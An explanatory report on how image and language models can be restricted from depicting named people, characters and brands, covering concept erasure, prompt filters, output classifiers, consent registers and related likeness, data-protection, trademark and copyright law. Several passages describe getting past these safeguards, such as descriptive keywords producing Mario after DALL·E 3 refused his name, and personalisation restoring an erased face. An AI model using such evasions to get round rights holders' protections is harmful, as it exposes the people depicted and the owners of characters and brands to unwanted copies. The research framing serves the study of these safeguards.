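# Restricting what generative models produce about named people, characters and brands

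## How a model can be stopped from depicting one named person, character or brand

Generative models learn to produce images, video or text from very large collections of existing material. These include photographs of well-known people, stills of cartoon characters and pictures of branded goods, so a trained model can often reproduce any of them when a user types the name. An entity restriction is any measure meant to prevent this for one particular person, fictional character or brand, as opposed to a category of content such as violence or nudity. *Erasing Concepts, Steering Generations* (Xie, Liu and Zhang, 2025) recounts how academic work on removing single concepts from image models has grown quickly since 2023. OpenAI's published accounts of its image services deal mainly with guardrails, which are checks placed around the model.

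An actor might ask a company that runs an image service to stop producing her face. She may rely on likeness or privacy law, while a request about a character or logo would more often rely on copyright or trademark. The company can act at seven points between the training photographs and the finished picture. These points differ in who can act there, what it takes to add another name, and what happens if the company publishes the model's weights (the numbers set during training), which lets anyone run the model on their own computer.

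| Place | Who can act there | Cost of one more entity | After release of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer | Some filtering before training; a new training run afterwards | Persists |
| Model weights | Anyone who holds the weights | From seconds of computing to thousands of training steps, plus possible damage to other entities | Persists until someone trains the entity back in |
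| Prompt filter | The service | An entry on a list, with its aliases | Lost |
| Prompt rewriting | The service | An entry or instruction, on top of a language-model call for every prompt | Lost |
| Negative prompt | Whoever runs the generation | A few keywords, and a way of telling when to use them | Lost |
| Output classifier | The service | Reference pictures, and more false matches | Lost |
| Consent register | A service with user accounts | Enrolment and an identity check | Lost |

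### From a name to a face

Most of the research concerns diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from pictures. During training, a program takes a picture $x_0$ and adds a little random noise at each of many steps:

$$x_t=\sqrt{\beta_t}\;\epsilon_t+\sqrt{1-\beta_t}\;x_{t-1}$$

Here $\epsilon_t$ is fresh Gaussian noise, and $\beta_t$ sets how much of it is added at step $t$. By the last step, almost nothing of the picture remains. A neural network is trained to predict the noise from the noisy picture, the step number and the caption. To generate a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and subtracts the predicted noise step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used open model, runs this process on a compressed version of the picture to reduce computation.

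The prompt enters through a text encoder, commonly CLIP, a network whose training matched pictures with captions. The encoder splits the prompt into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each into a vector, a list of numbers. Cross-attention layers inside the denoising network then bring these vectors to bear on the picture:

$$\text{Attention}(Q,K,V)=\text{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{T}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V,\qquad Q=fW_Q,\quad K=cW_K,\quad V=cW_V$$

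The matrix $f$ holds the features of the half-finished picture, one row per location, and $c$ holds the token vectors. $W_Q$, $W_K$ and $W_V$ are weights, and $d_k$ is the length of each key vector. The product $QK^T$ measures how well each location matches each token, the softmax turns each location's scores into shares that add up to one, and $V$ holds what each token contributes. When the prompt is for a photo of the actor in a park, locations where a head is forming give large shares to the tokens of her name, and $W_V$ projects those tokens into features of her eyes, jaw and hair. The next denoising step moves the picture towards those features. Every cross-attention layer repeats this calculation at every step.

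The model can produce her face without being given her name, because other words can yield vectors with much the same effect. Her name is one point in a fairly large region of vectors that correspond to her face. *A Concept is More Than a Word* (Pham, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) added noise to the text vectors of a prompt and found that the model still generated the concept with high probability.

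Newer image models differ in how they connect the prompt to the image. *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers* (Zarei, Basu and colleagues, 2025) examined three of them, including PixArt-α, which keeps the cross-attention described above, and FLUX, which processes the prompt and the image in parallel branches that meet in shared attention layers. In 2025, OpenAI embedded image generation in GPT-4o, the general model then behind ChatGPT (*Addendum to GPT-4o System Card*, 2025). GPT-4o generates images autoregressively, piece by piece, as it does text, without a separate diffusion network guided by a text encoder. Methods that edit Stable Diffusion's cross-attention matrices therefore have no direct counterpart in GPT-4o.

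### One request, seven places

**Training data.** The most thorough way to stop a model from depicting the actor would be to keep her out of its training set. A developer could search captions for her name and run face recognition on the pictures, but only before training. Pham and colleagues point out that retraining from scratch is expensive and that unwanted concepts often persist despite filtering. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) describes filtering to reduce personal information in the training data but mentions no filtering for particular people.

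**Model weights.** Concept erasure changes an image model so that it no longer produces a given concept. To erase an actor, the developer typically picks a neutral "anchor" phrase, such as "a woman", and makes the model treat her name like that phrase. One family of methods trains the network until the noise it predicts for her name matches the noise it predicts for the anchor, which usually takes thousands of iterations. Another changes the cross-attention weights so that they project her name to where the original weights projected the anchor. Some versions calculate the new weights directly from a formula, without further training (a closed-form edit). Xie and colleagues cite one such method, RECE, that needs under three seconds per concept. At that rate a thousand requests would take less than an hour, so the damage each edit does to other names is probably a bigger obstacle to scale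 than computing time.

An edit to the weights stays in the file when it is shared, so it is the natural remedy for a developer who publishes models. However, others could reverse it. Zarei and colleagues also describe personalisation, a routine technique for teaching a model a new subject from a few reference photos. Anyone with the published weights and a few pictures of the actor could use it to restore her face, or to add it to a model that never trained on her.

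**Prompt filter.** The easiest measure for a hosted service is to block prompts that contain listed names. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) describes text blocklists, prompt classifiers and refusals by ChatGPT as safeguards for the image model. By September 2026, OpenAI was using language models to check each request against its policies before the image model received it. Such checks are part of the product more than the model. OpenAI noted, for example, that ChatGPT and OpenAI's API could apply different safeguards to the same DALL·E 3.

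**Prompt rewriting.** ChatGPT also rewrote prompts before passing them on. It changed a request for LeBron James as a jockey to one for a professional basketball player as a jockey, so the user still got a picture. The weakness is that a rewrite can remove a name but keep the details that identify its owner. *Fantastic Copyrighted Beasts and How (Not) to Generate Them* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2024) simulated the procedure with the one-word prompt "Mario", the plumber from Nintendo's video games. The new prompt left out his name but still described him: a man from the world of classic video games with a red shirt, blue overalls, a bushy moustache and a red cap. The paper concluded that rewriting is not enough on its own and recommended combining it with negative prompts.

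**Negative prompts.** A negative prompt is a second text that lists what the picture should avoid. At each denoising step the program predicts the noise once for the prompt and once for the negative prompt, then moves away from the second prediction:

$$\hat\epsilon=\epsilon_{\text{neg}}+w\,(\epsilon_{\text{prompt}}-\epsilon_{\text{neg}}),\qquad w>1$$

A negative prompt adds almost no computation, because diffusion systems commonly make a second prediction anyway, with an empty text that the negative prompt can replace. But the negative prompt has to pass through the same text encoder, and Stable Diffusion's encoder accepts only 77 tokens, too few for thousands of names. The service must therefore first work out which entity a prompt is likely to produce, which is difficult with an indirect prompt (one that describes the entity without naming it).

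**Output classifier.** An output classifier checks the finished picture, so its result does not depend on how the user worded the request. OpenAI added one for public figures after early users of DALL·E 3 received pictures of them without asking for anyone by name. To protect the actor, the service would have to compare every generated face with reference pictures of her, and false matches would become more common as the list of protected people grew. If each comparison had a 1 in 100,000 chance of a false match, and the errors were independent, checking against a list of 2,000 people would wrongly flag about 2% of faces. The check gives little protection on a published model because, as Pham and colleagues note, users can easily switch such filters off.

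**Consent register.** The remaining option is to record who has agreed to what. When OpenAI launched its image generator in GPT-4o in March 2025, it offered an opt-out list to anyone its models could depict. Its head of model behaviour explained the choice in Reservoir Samples' *Thoughts on setting policy for new AI capabilities*. An opt-out list requires the actor to find out about the service and object. Six months later OpenAI reversed the default for video, stating in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) that the service would block videos of real people except users who had consented through a feature called cameo. The feature later became "characters", and OpenAI promised in *Creating with Sora safely* that only the person depicted would decide who could use the likeness, and could revoke access at any time. Under an opt-in system the actor no longer has to object, but the service still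 has to recognise her, because the register only lists the people the filters should let through.

Registers that belong to no single service also need a filter, a classifier or an edit to carry out their restrictions. In June 2026, the nonprofit RSL Media opened a free Human Consent Registry for people who want to set terms for AI uses of their identity (Stanciuc, *Actress Cate Blanchett launches a free registry tool*, 2026). The standard behind it lets a rights holder mark an identity, a character, a trademark or a creative work as allowed, allowed with terms, or prohibited (Venable, *A New Framework for AI Permissions in Entertainment*, 2026). These marks are machine-readable but not binding, and heise online's *Hollywood heavyweights support new rights standard for AI systems* stressed that their effect depends on whether AI providers read and enforce them.

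### What a language model holds about a person

The actor might also want a chatbot to stop making statements about her. A language model predicts each next token from the text so far, and training adjusts billions of weights to improve those predictions. When her name appears in a prompt, successive layers add information that training has associated with the name, such as her profession or her films, to the vector at that position. Later layers use the part relevant to the question. The model has no single record of her, because each association depends on many weights that are also used for other people and other facts. Unlearning means changing a model so that it behaves as if it had not learned certain data. To unlearn a whole person, developers usually collect texts about her and train the model against them. *A Survey on Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Tan and colleagues,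 2025) considers this significantly harder than removing particular passages, because facts about one entity are connected to facts about others. A film's cast list, for example, concerns everyone in it. The survey adds that complete retraining is generally infeasible for large models, so there is no model trained without the data to compare the result with.

### Why an entity is unlike a category

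A service can train one classifier for nudity and use it for every customer, but requests to block particular people, characters or brands keep arriving, and each adds a new target. A filter can match the target's name, but an actor may also have a stage name, a married name and a famous role, and people will misspell all of them. A filter that matches text will also block other people who share the actor's name.

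Erasing one actor from a model may also harm its pictures of other actors of similar age and appearance. Pham and colleagues give the example of erasing "man", which also harms a model's pictures of women because both concepts involve faces and bodies. Characters from one studio, or rival brands of sports shoe, plausibly share features too.

The main difficulty is that a user can describe an entity's recognisable look without naming it. Luxi He and colleagues found that the keywords "videogame, plumber" consistently produced Mario. Sometimes no description is needed. OpenAI warned that some common objects are so strongly associated with a brand that the branded version may appear in an ordinary realistic scene.

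Named people and characters may be easier to target than animals in one respect. Zarei and colleagues measured how much the tokens of a name contributed to the image in each block of layers, then fed a neutral prompt to only the highest-scoring blocks. In FLUX, this suppressed celebrities and copyrighted characters much more than animals, which suggests that the model's knowledge of animals is more spread out. An edit confined to a few blocks might therefore remove a celebrity and leave most of the model unchanged. However, the experiment traced named entities, and a prompt that describes the same face without naming the person could take effect in other blocks.

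### Three tests

Each of these measures can be tested on whether the target disappears, whether everything else survives, and whether the removal holds when users choose other words. For image models, researchers usually run a detector over the output and report the share of images in which it still recognises target entities ($Acc_e$, lower is better) and entities the model should still produce ($Acc_r$, higher is better). The third test repeats the first with indirect prompts or deliberate attacks. The detectors make mistakes; the one that He and colleagues used was right 82.5% of the time.

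A method that stops a model from depicting one person can also damage its depictions of other people, so both effects need to be tested. *GEM* (2026) compares methods for removing a celebrity, such as Albert Einstein, from FLUX. With EraseFlow, the model produced no recognisable picture of the target in 100 attempts, but the average score for three politicians it was meant to keep depicting (Nelson Mandela, Hillary Clinton and Barack Obama) fell from 100 to 30.67. With GEM, the method that the paper introduces, the model produced two recognisable pictures of the target, and the politicians' average score fell only to 90.00.

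DALL·E 3 refused prompts that named Mario or Batman, but He and colleagues got images of both by using descriptive keywords instead of the names. OpenAI's own evaluation found a smaller gap for public figures. The released system produced none on 500 synthetic prompts that asked for them, whereas an early version had produced them in 2.5% of images. OpenAI also tested 500 prompts from real users, chosen because they were likely to yield public figures, though not all asked for them explicitly. About 0.7% of these still produced public figures. The system refused another 62.8%, and OpenAI did not report how many of those requests it could have met with a harmless picture.

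## What likeness, privacy, trademark and copyright law ask for

A service that refuses the prompt "Mario" but still draws him from a description may comply with one law but not another. Likeness law protects a person's recognisable face and voice. Data-protection law gives people rights over information about them. Trademark law protects the signs buyers use to identify who made a product, and copyright law protects how an artist has drawn a character. Most of these rules apply when someone produces or publishes something. Data-protection law can also apply to what a model stores, and courts disagree about whether copyright law does.

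| Law | What triggers a duty | Outputs or weights | Is blocking the name enough? | What stays lawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likeness | Using or sharing a recognisable face or voice without consent | Outputs, plus some tools built mainly for such copies | No | News, commentary and most satire; people who share the name |
| Data protection | Wrong or unlawfully processed data about a living person | Outputs, and weights if someone could extract the data | Unsettled | Processing necessary for free expression |
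| Trademark | Using a sign in trade so that it confuses buyers or exploits a famous mark | Outputs | No | Honest reference, comparison, unrelated firms with the same name |
| Copyright | Copying a character's distinctive appearance | Outputs; courts disagree about weights | No | Public-domain versions, some parody and criticism |

### A person's face and voice

The United States has no general federal law on likeness. Protection comes mainly from the state-law right of publicity, which lets people control the commercial use of their identity. California's statute makes a person liable for knowingly using someone's name, voice, signature, photograph or likeness on goods or in advertising without consent. An advertiser who generated an actor's face for a perfume campaign would break this rule, but a fan who generated the same face and just kept the picture probably would not.

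Courts have extended the right beyond names. In *White v. Samsung* (1992), a federal appeals court let Vanna White, the hostess of *Wheel of Fortune*, sue over an advertisement that showed a robot in a blonde wig, gown and jewellery beside a game-show board. The advertisement neither named nor pictured her, but the court reasoned that viewers would recognise the reference to her. Four years earlier, the same court had let the singer Bette Midler sue Ford over a commercial that used a sound-alike of her voice. Describing an actor to an image model without naming her therefore gives an advertiser little protection.

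Likeness laws mostly apply to whoever uses the picture, but Tennessee's ELVIS Act, in force since July 2024, also applies to some toolmakers. It adds the voice, including a simulated voice, to the state's protection of name, photograph and likeness. It also makes people liable for distributing a tool whose primary purpose or function is to produce a person's photograph, voice or likeness without permission. An app that clones one country singer's voice fits that description, but a general image generator that can draw her among millions of other subjects fits it poorly, so the act gives its developer little reason to remove her likeness from the model's weights. The act allows news, commentary, satire and parody to the extent that the First Amendment's guarantee of free speech protects them.

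Congress is considering the NO FAKES Act, which would give every individual a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and visual likeness, as Donaldson explains in *Senate Committee Advances Bill to Protect Name, Image, Likeness and Voice* (2026). People and companies would be liable for producing or distributing a replica without consent. Online platforms would have to remove deepfakes that the person portrayed had not licensed, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026). The Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill unanimously on 18 June 2026, the last action listed in *NO FAKES Act of 2026* (2026), a page from the legislation tracker LegiScan.

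Because the bill covers production as well as distribution, it could affect a company that generates pictures on its own servers, depending largely on how the final text treats general-purpose tools. An earlier version, introduced in April 2025, mainly covered products and services that their makers had designed or marketed for unauthorised replicas. Under either approach the right attaches to the replica itself, so a filter on the actor's name would reduce the number of replicas but would not excuse one that a user obtained by describing her.

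The TAKE IT DOWN Act has been federal law since May 2025, but it covers only intimate images published without consent, including AI-generated ones. Platforms must remove such an image within 48 hours of a valid notice, as the European Commission's IP Helpdesk notes in *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). This duty applies to a particular posted file and does not require the developer of the model that made it to change anything.

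Denmark may soon protect everyone against realistic imitations, including people whose faces have no commercial value. Its culture minister, Zenia Stampe, introduced a bill on 8 October 2026 and hoped it would take effect at the new year, according to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026). Section 73a of the *Draft act amending the Copyright Act*, which the government had earlier sent to the EU, would forbid anyone to make realistic, digitally generated imitations of a person's physical characteristics available to the public without consent. The protection would cover foreigners as well as Danes and last until 50 years after the person's death. Section 65a would give performers similar control over imitations of their performances.

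The Danish draft regulates sharing but not generation. Someone who made a fake video of the actor and showed it to nobody would not breach section 73a, and neither would the developer of the model. The drafters mainly wanted to give people a clear legal ground for reporting such videos to platforms, which must act on illegal content under the EU's Digital Services Act. They proposed removal from the platform as a remedy and no criminal penalties for breaching section 73a. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) expected the largest platforms to block illegal imitations for visitors in Denmark but leave them visible in other countries.

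### Information about a person

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identifiable living person, whether or not somebody uses it commercially. Under Article 5(1)(d), an organisation must keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to erase or correct inaccurate data. People have a right to have errors about them corrected under Article 16, and a right to erasure under Article 17 on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing, withdrawn consent or a successful objection. The organisation normally has one month to respond to a request. Complaints about ChatGPT's false statements about named people have relied on these provisions.

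Correction and erasure call for different measures. If a chatbot wrongly states that the actor was convicted of fraud, blocking her name will stop the statement. It will also stop the chatbot from answering questions about her films or other people with her name, and it will not supply the correct information, which she may want under Article 16.

The right to erasure covers a language model's weights only if they count as personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in a July 2024 discussion paper that a language model stores no personal data, because its weights record relations between fragments of words. In the authority's view, people can therefore exercise their rights over a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but not over the model itself.

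The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, took a stricter view that December in its Opinion 28/2024. It reasoned that a model's weights can absorb personal data even though they represent the data only as numbers. A developer can treat a model trained on personal data as anonymous only if the risk of someone extracting that data from the model and the risk of queries revealing it, intentionally or not, are both insignificant. Regulators must judge this case by case, considering all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to obtain the data.

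How far a request for erasure goes depends on whether personal data can be extracted from the model. If someone could extract facts about the actor from the weights, the developer processes her data by storing the model, and Article 17 can apply to the weights as well as to the answers. If the model is anonymous, she can still object to the copies in the training set, to logs of conversations about her and to what the chatbot writes. Facts about a famous person are probably more likely to be extractable than facts about a private one, since it is hard to argue that a model holds nothing about someone when it readily answers questions about her career.

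It is unsettled whether a filter on her name would then be enough. Developers can argue that the reasonable steps in Article 5(1)(d) do not include retraining a whole model. The Board also says that output filters and techniques for suppressing personal data after training can help a developer justify its processing. Search engines offer a partial precedent. Since the EU Court of Justice decided *Google Spain* in 2014, they have had to remove certain links from the results for a person's name, even when the linked pages could lawfully stay online.

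However, a chatbot writes the false sentence itself instead of linking to someone else's page, as a search engine does. A filter also leaves the data in the model's weights, where a differently worded question might retrieve it. The Board's opinion leaves regulators free to demand more than a filter. If a developer has processed personal data unlawfully, they can order it to erase the data or, if lesser measures would not be enough, the whole model. The opinion is guidance to regulators, not a court judgment, so a judge could still decide differently.

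The most important exception to Article 17 of the GDPR protects processing that is necessary for freedom of expression and information, so a politician could not normally use the article to suppress accurate reporting about a bribery trial. The GDPR does not cover the dead, and it gives no rights to the owner of a fictional character or a brand.

### Brands and watermarks

A trademark owner can generally object when a business uses the same or a similar sign in trade and buyers are likely to be confused. The owner of a famous mark may not need to show likely confusion if the business takes unfair advantage of the mark's reputation or damages it. Owners cannot object to every appearance of the word or logo.

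The High Court in London applied these rules to an image model in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, decided on 4 November 2025. Getty licenses stock photographs and puts watermarks across the previews on its websites. Stability AI's Stable Diffusion had been trained on pictures with these watermarks, and some versions of the model reproduced them, often distorted, on generated pictures. Getty argued that this infringed its trademarks.

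Getty succeeded on only a small part of its trademark claim. Faegre Drinker's *First Major Judgment on How UK Copyright Law Applies to Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes the infringement as limited and historic. According to the law firm CMS, it consisted of isolated reproductions of the iStock watermark and, for version 2.1 of the model, of the Getty Images watermark. The court rejected the claims based on the reputation of Getty's marks. The judgment therefore supports liability for particular watermarks in particular outputs, but gives little support to a brand owner who wants the brand removed from a model.

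The finding still stood after the first round of applications to appeal. Mondaq's *Getty granted permission to appeal secondary copyright infringement findings* reports that the judge refused Stability permission to challenge it. Stability's only remaining option was to ask the Court of Appeal directly, according to IPKat's *Permission to appeal granted in Getty Images v Stability copyright claim*. Getty won permission to appeal on copyright.

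Blocking the word "Getty" in prompts would not reliably prevent this kind of infringement, because a model can learn that press photographs tend to carry a watermark and add one even when the prompt mentions no agency. A developer could do more by removing watermarked pictures from the training data or checking generated pictures for logos.

Even a perfect logo detector could not determine whether a use is lawful, because that often depends on what happens to the picture afterwards. A reporter might use a generated picture of a company's shoes to illustrate an article about its factories, while a trader might use the same picture to sell counterfeits. UK and EU law also allow a business to refer honestly to another company's goods, and to compare products under certain conditions. In a 2023 case about a dog toy shaped like a Jack Daniel's bottle, the US Supreme Court refused to give parodists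 special free-speech protection when they use someone else's mark as a brand for their own goods.

Blocking a list of names would cause further trouble, because unrelated companies can hold trademarks in the same name. Delta is both an airline and a maker of taps, and Dove soap and Dove chocolate have unrelated owners. Each word also has an ordinary meaning, so a filter that blocked "dove" would stop people from making pictures of the bird.

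### Characters, and what counts as a copy

Copyright protects the creative expression in a character, but normally not the name alone. In *DC Comics v. Towle* (2015), a case about replicas of Batman's car, a US appeals court held that a character qualifies for protection if it has physical as well as conceptual qualities, is recognisable wherever it appears, and is especially distinctive. Under this approach, a claim depends on how closely the picture matches the character. Nintendo would therefore have much the same complaint about a picture of Mario whether the user typed his name or only described him.

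The most prominent dispute about characters involves Midjourney, which runs an image service. Disney and Universal sued it in federal court in California in June 2025, and Warner Bros. Discovery sued in September. The studios allege that Midjourney produces polished pictures of characters such as Darth Vader and Superman when users ask for them. Warner Bros. also alleges that its characters appeared in response to the prompt "classic comic book superhero battle", which names none of them. The studios argue that Midjourney already has technical tools to block violence and nudity and could use similar ones for characters.

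Midjourney's defence is fair use, the US exception that permits some copying without a licence. In its answer to Disney and Universal's lawsuit, it argued that people have legitimate reasons to make pictures of famous characters, including fan art, experimentation and social criticism. The argument has some force against a demand for total removal, but it is weaker when a user of a subscription service asks only for a good picture of Darth Vader, because that picture may compete with ones Disney licenses.

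The studios accuse Midjourney of direct infringement, as the maker of the pictures, and of secondary infringement, as the company responsible for its users' infringement. The secondary claim became harder to win in March 2026, when the US Supreme Court decided *Cox v. Sony*, a case about an internet provider whose customers had pirated music. The court held that a provider is liable only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, as shown by encouraging infringement or offering a service tailored to it. Knowing that some customers infringe is not enough. Midjourney can now argue that its tool has many lawful uses. The studios can reply that an internet provider merely carries files, while Midjourney's own machines draw the characters. No court had ruled by then on whether Midjourney had infringed, so the studios' demands in these complaints are not established legal requirements.

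Direct infringement in US law does not depend on intent, so a filter helps against that claim only by preventing infringing pictures. Each one that gets through could still count as infringement. Against a claim of secondary infringement, a serious attempt to block characters would also be evidence that the company did not intend its users to infringe.

European courts may also hold the provider responsible for outputs. In November 2026, an adviser to the EU's highest court suggested that Google could be liable for copyright-infringing answers from its Gemini chatbot, according to Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion*. The court need not follow the opinion, which concerned news articles, but a rule that makes providers liable for generated text would be hard to limit to text.

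These claims about outputs do not settle whether the weights are themselves an unlawful copy. Getty raised that question in London after abandoning two other claims. Tobitt (2025) reports that it withdrew its claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place in the UK. It also dropped its copyright claim about outputs, since Stability had blocked the prompts that produced the disputed pictures, which in effect gave Getty what it wanted. Blocking prompts can thus end such a claim, at least when the claimant has listed the prompts. In a later ruling, *Getty Images (US), Inc & Ors v Stability AI Ltd*, the High Court of England and Wales had the order record that Getty had abandoned these claims, so that nobody could later suggest the court had decided them.

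Getty's remaining claim was that Stability had brought an "infringing copy" into the UK by making the model available there. The court accepted that an intangible model could in principle be an "article" under the UK statute, but found that Stable Diffusion's weights did not contain copies of Getty's photographs. Getty argues that they don't have to, because something can be an infringing copy under the statute without a copy ever having been made. The judge gave permission to appeal because the point could affect AI models and software far beyond this case. Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* reported in November 2026 that the appeal was about to reach the Court of Appeal.

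A week after the London judgment, the Munich Regional Court took a different view of a different model, ruling in *GEMA v. OpenAI* that song lyrics memorised in a language model's weights were reproductions under German copyright law. The rulings do not directly conflict, because the lyrics could be retrieved almost word for word with simple prompts, whereas the London court found no stored photographs. A character may fall between the two cases, because a model that can draw Mario in any pose has evidently retained the features that make him recognisable, without necessarily storing any one picture of him.

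If courts extend the Munich reasoning to characters, developers who publish weights will face the greatest difficulty. Changing the weights would become a legal remedy as well as a technical option, because a prompt filter leaves them unaltered. If the London reasoning prevails, a developer could keep the model as it is and focus on what users receive.

Copyright also expires, sometimes for one version of a character before others. The Mickey Mouse of the 1928 film *Steamboat Willie* entered the US public domain in January 2024, while later versions remained under copyright. A filter on the words "Mickey Mouse" blocks them all. A more accurate filter would have to distinguish the early design from the later ones, and it might still block a lawful parody of a later version.

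### The dispute over breadth

Performers and rights holders argue that people should not have to track down every copy of their voice or likeness. The Recording Academy's *NO FAKES Act Passes Senate Judiciary Committee* welcomed the vote as a step towards the first comprehensive federal protection of voice and likeness. The Danish drafters stress that manipulated videos spread quickly and that almost anyone can now easily copy an artist's voice and appearance. A right that begins only after publication may therefore come too late to prevent the damage, which is the best argument for requiring consent in advance.

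NetChoice, a trade association of internet companies, and the American Civil Liberties Union both opposed the NO FAKES bill, according to Ground News' *AI Deepfakes Bill Advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee*. They warned of a "heckler's veto", in which a complaint is enough to get lawful material taken down. NetChoice's Amy Bos argued that the bill would give platforms a financial incentive to remove too much. That seems plausible, because leaving up an unlawful replica could bring a penalty of up to $750,000, while wrongly removing a parody would usually cost a platform little.

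Some senators who supported the bill also had doubts about it. Cogent Strategies' *Your Face, Your Voice, Your Right* reports that Mike Lee, Ted Cruz and Eric Schmitt raised First Amendment concerns before the unanimous vote, and that Alex Padilla noted the burden on platforms. The vote therefore shows broad agreement that people need protection from digital replicas, but it does not show agreement that the bill's exceptions are wide enough.

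In Denmark, the argument is mostly about satire. The October bill would still allow satire, parody and political or social criticism unless they amount to misinformation that seriously endangers others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Justitia, a Danish think tank, warned during consultation on the draft that this limit could leave satirists unsure what they may publish, especially since Danish law does not clearly define "misinformation". A member of parliament raised this objection with the minister in a written question, Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 29*.

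Somebody turned a photograph from the minister's profile into a video in which she appeared to speak. She told B.T. that even if such a video were labelled as satire or posted on a satire page, she would still find it deeply intrusive to see her own face and body manipulated. She conceded that the boundary would be hard to draw and wanted the courts to draw it. In practice, a platform will often have to decide before a court does, and an image service that blocks her name decides before any image is made.

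Critics have also objected to the use of copyright law. Bernt Hugenholtz, a professor of copyright law, argued in 2025 that the Danish and Dutch proposals had the right idea but the wrong legal framework. Folketinget's *Spørgsmål 26* asked the minister about a related tension, that copyright traditionally helps people circulate creative work through licences and payment, whereas the Danish proposal aims to stop imitations from circulating. If a likeness can be licensed, a young performer might also sign away control of hers, leaving a studio to decide what a model may do with it. NO FAKES would limit that risk by capping licences for digital replicas at ten years.

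## Theory: why removing one name disturbs others

Closed-form edits are fast, but removing one actor can change how the model depicts other people. The text encoder places every name in the same vector space, and the edit acts on that whole space, so names whose vectors overlap with the actor's can change too. The mathematics involves little more than matrix multiplication, and it implies a limit on how many names such an edit can handle exactly.

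### The edit as a least-squares problem

Let $W$ stand for either of the cross-attention matrices $W_K$ and $W_V$, and write vectors as columns, so that a name with vector $c$ produces the output $Wc$. The developer adds a matrix $D$, and $W$ becomes $W+D$. Ideally, the edit would meet two conditions:

$$(W+D)\,c_1=Wc_*,\qquad D\,c_0=0$$

Here $c_1$ is the target's vector, $c_*$ is the vector for a harmless anchor such as "person", and $c_0$ is the vector for a retained name. The first condition makes the actor's name produce the output that "person" used to produce, and the second keeps the retained name's output unchanged.

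With many names, the developer stacks the vectors side by side into matrices $C_1$, $C_*$ and $C_0$. Unified Concept Editing (UCE), the method that Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, does not insist on either condition. It looks for the $D$ with the smallest total squared error:

$$\min_D\;\|(W+D)C_1-WC_*\|^2+\|DC_0\|^2$$

The first term is the erasure error and the second is the preservation error. Both are quadratic in $D$, so the minimum lies where the derivative is zero:

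$$\big((W+D)C_1-WC_*\big)C_1^{\top}+DC_0C_0^{\top}=0$$

Collecting the terms that contain $D$ gives the formula:

$$D=W(C_*-C_1)\,C_1^{\top}\big(C_1C_1^{\top}+C_0C_0^{\top}\big)^{-1}$$

The factor $W(C_*-C_1)$ contains the change required for each target. $C_1^{\top}$ and the inverse together determine how strongly any incoming vector triggers each change. $C_1^{\top}$ measures the vector's overlap with the targets, and the inverse corrects for overlaps among all the listed names. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) note in *SPEED* that in practice the bracket also includes a multiple of the identity matrix, $\lambda I$, which guarantees that the inverse exists.

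### Three names in two dimensions

A small example shows what happens to retained names. Let $W$ be the identity matrix, so that every name's output equals its vector. The target is $(1,0)$, the anchor is $(0,1)$ and the retained name is $(0.8,0.6)$. All three have length 1, and the target and the retained name have a cosine similarity of 0.8.

The edit has to add $(-1,1)$ to the target and nothing to the retained name. It can therefore respond only to the part of a vector that is perpendicular to $(0.8,0.6)$, which is the part along $(0.6,-0.8)$. The target's component in that direction is only 0.6, so the edit has to amplify it:

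$$D=\frac{1}{0.6}\begin{pmatrix}-1\\1\end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix}0.6&-0.8\end{pmatrix}\approx\begin{pmatrix}-1&1.33\\1&-1.33\end{pmatrix}$$

The norm of this matrix (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) is $\sqrt2/0.6$, or 2.36. If the two names had been perpendicular, the edit could have used the target's full length, and the norm would have been $\sqrt2$, or 1.41.

*Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) derives the general version. The norm of the smallest exact edit is the size of the required change divided by the length of the part of the target's vector that no combination of retained vectors can reproduce. If the similarity in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.8, the norm would be about 10. Lookalikes and characters from the same studio may well have vectors that are this similar.

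A third name, which is on neither list, starts at $(0.6,0.8)$. The edit moves it by 0.66 to about $(1.07,0.33)$, much closer to the target's old output. In this example, a prompt for an unrelated person would pick up features of the actor the developer wanted to remove. The anchor moves even further, by 1.89.

An edit with a larger norm does not necessarily move every bystander further. The edit with norm 1.41 would have moved the third name by 0.85. The norm is the furthest that one of these edits can move a name of length 1, and a name at $(0.6,-0.8)$ would move by the full 2.36.

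Zhang and colleagues shrink the edit by choosing a different anchor. They replace the fixed word with the part of the target's vector that lies within a "safe" subspace, which the developer builds from several acceptable concepts. If the retained name alone defined that subspace in this example, the anchor would be $(0.64,0.48)$ and the norm would fall to exactly 1. But that anchor is a shorter copy of the retained name's vector, so a prompt for the actor would tend to produce the retained person. The safe concepts should therefore be generic.

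### Why the error grows with the list

Without the $\lambda I$ term, UCE's formula gives the same matrix as above, with no preservation error, because a matrix can map two independent vectors in a plane to any chosen outputs. With the term included and $\lambda=0.1$, the formula meets neither condition exactly. The target moves only 81% of the way to the anchor, and the retained name moves by 0.20.

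Li and colleagues prove that UCE's preservation error has a lower bound above zero when the formula includes this extra term. Their proof holds only if the retained and target vectors overlap, a condition they don't state, since the error would be zero if every retained vector were perpendicular to every target. The vectors for people's names almost certainly overlap, so this gap matters little here.

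Zhang and colleagues describe the damage for a single target. Writing $N$ for the matrix that the formula inverts, the retained name moves by this fraction of the distance that the target moves:

$$\frac{\|Dc_0\|}{\|Dc_1\|}=\frac{|c_1^{\top}N^{-1}c_0|}{c_1^{\top}N^{-1}c_1}$$

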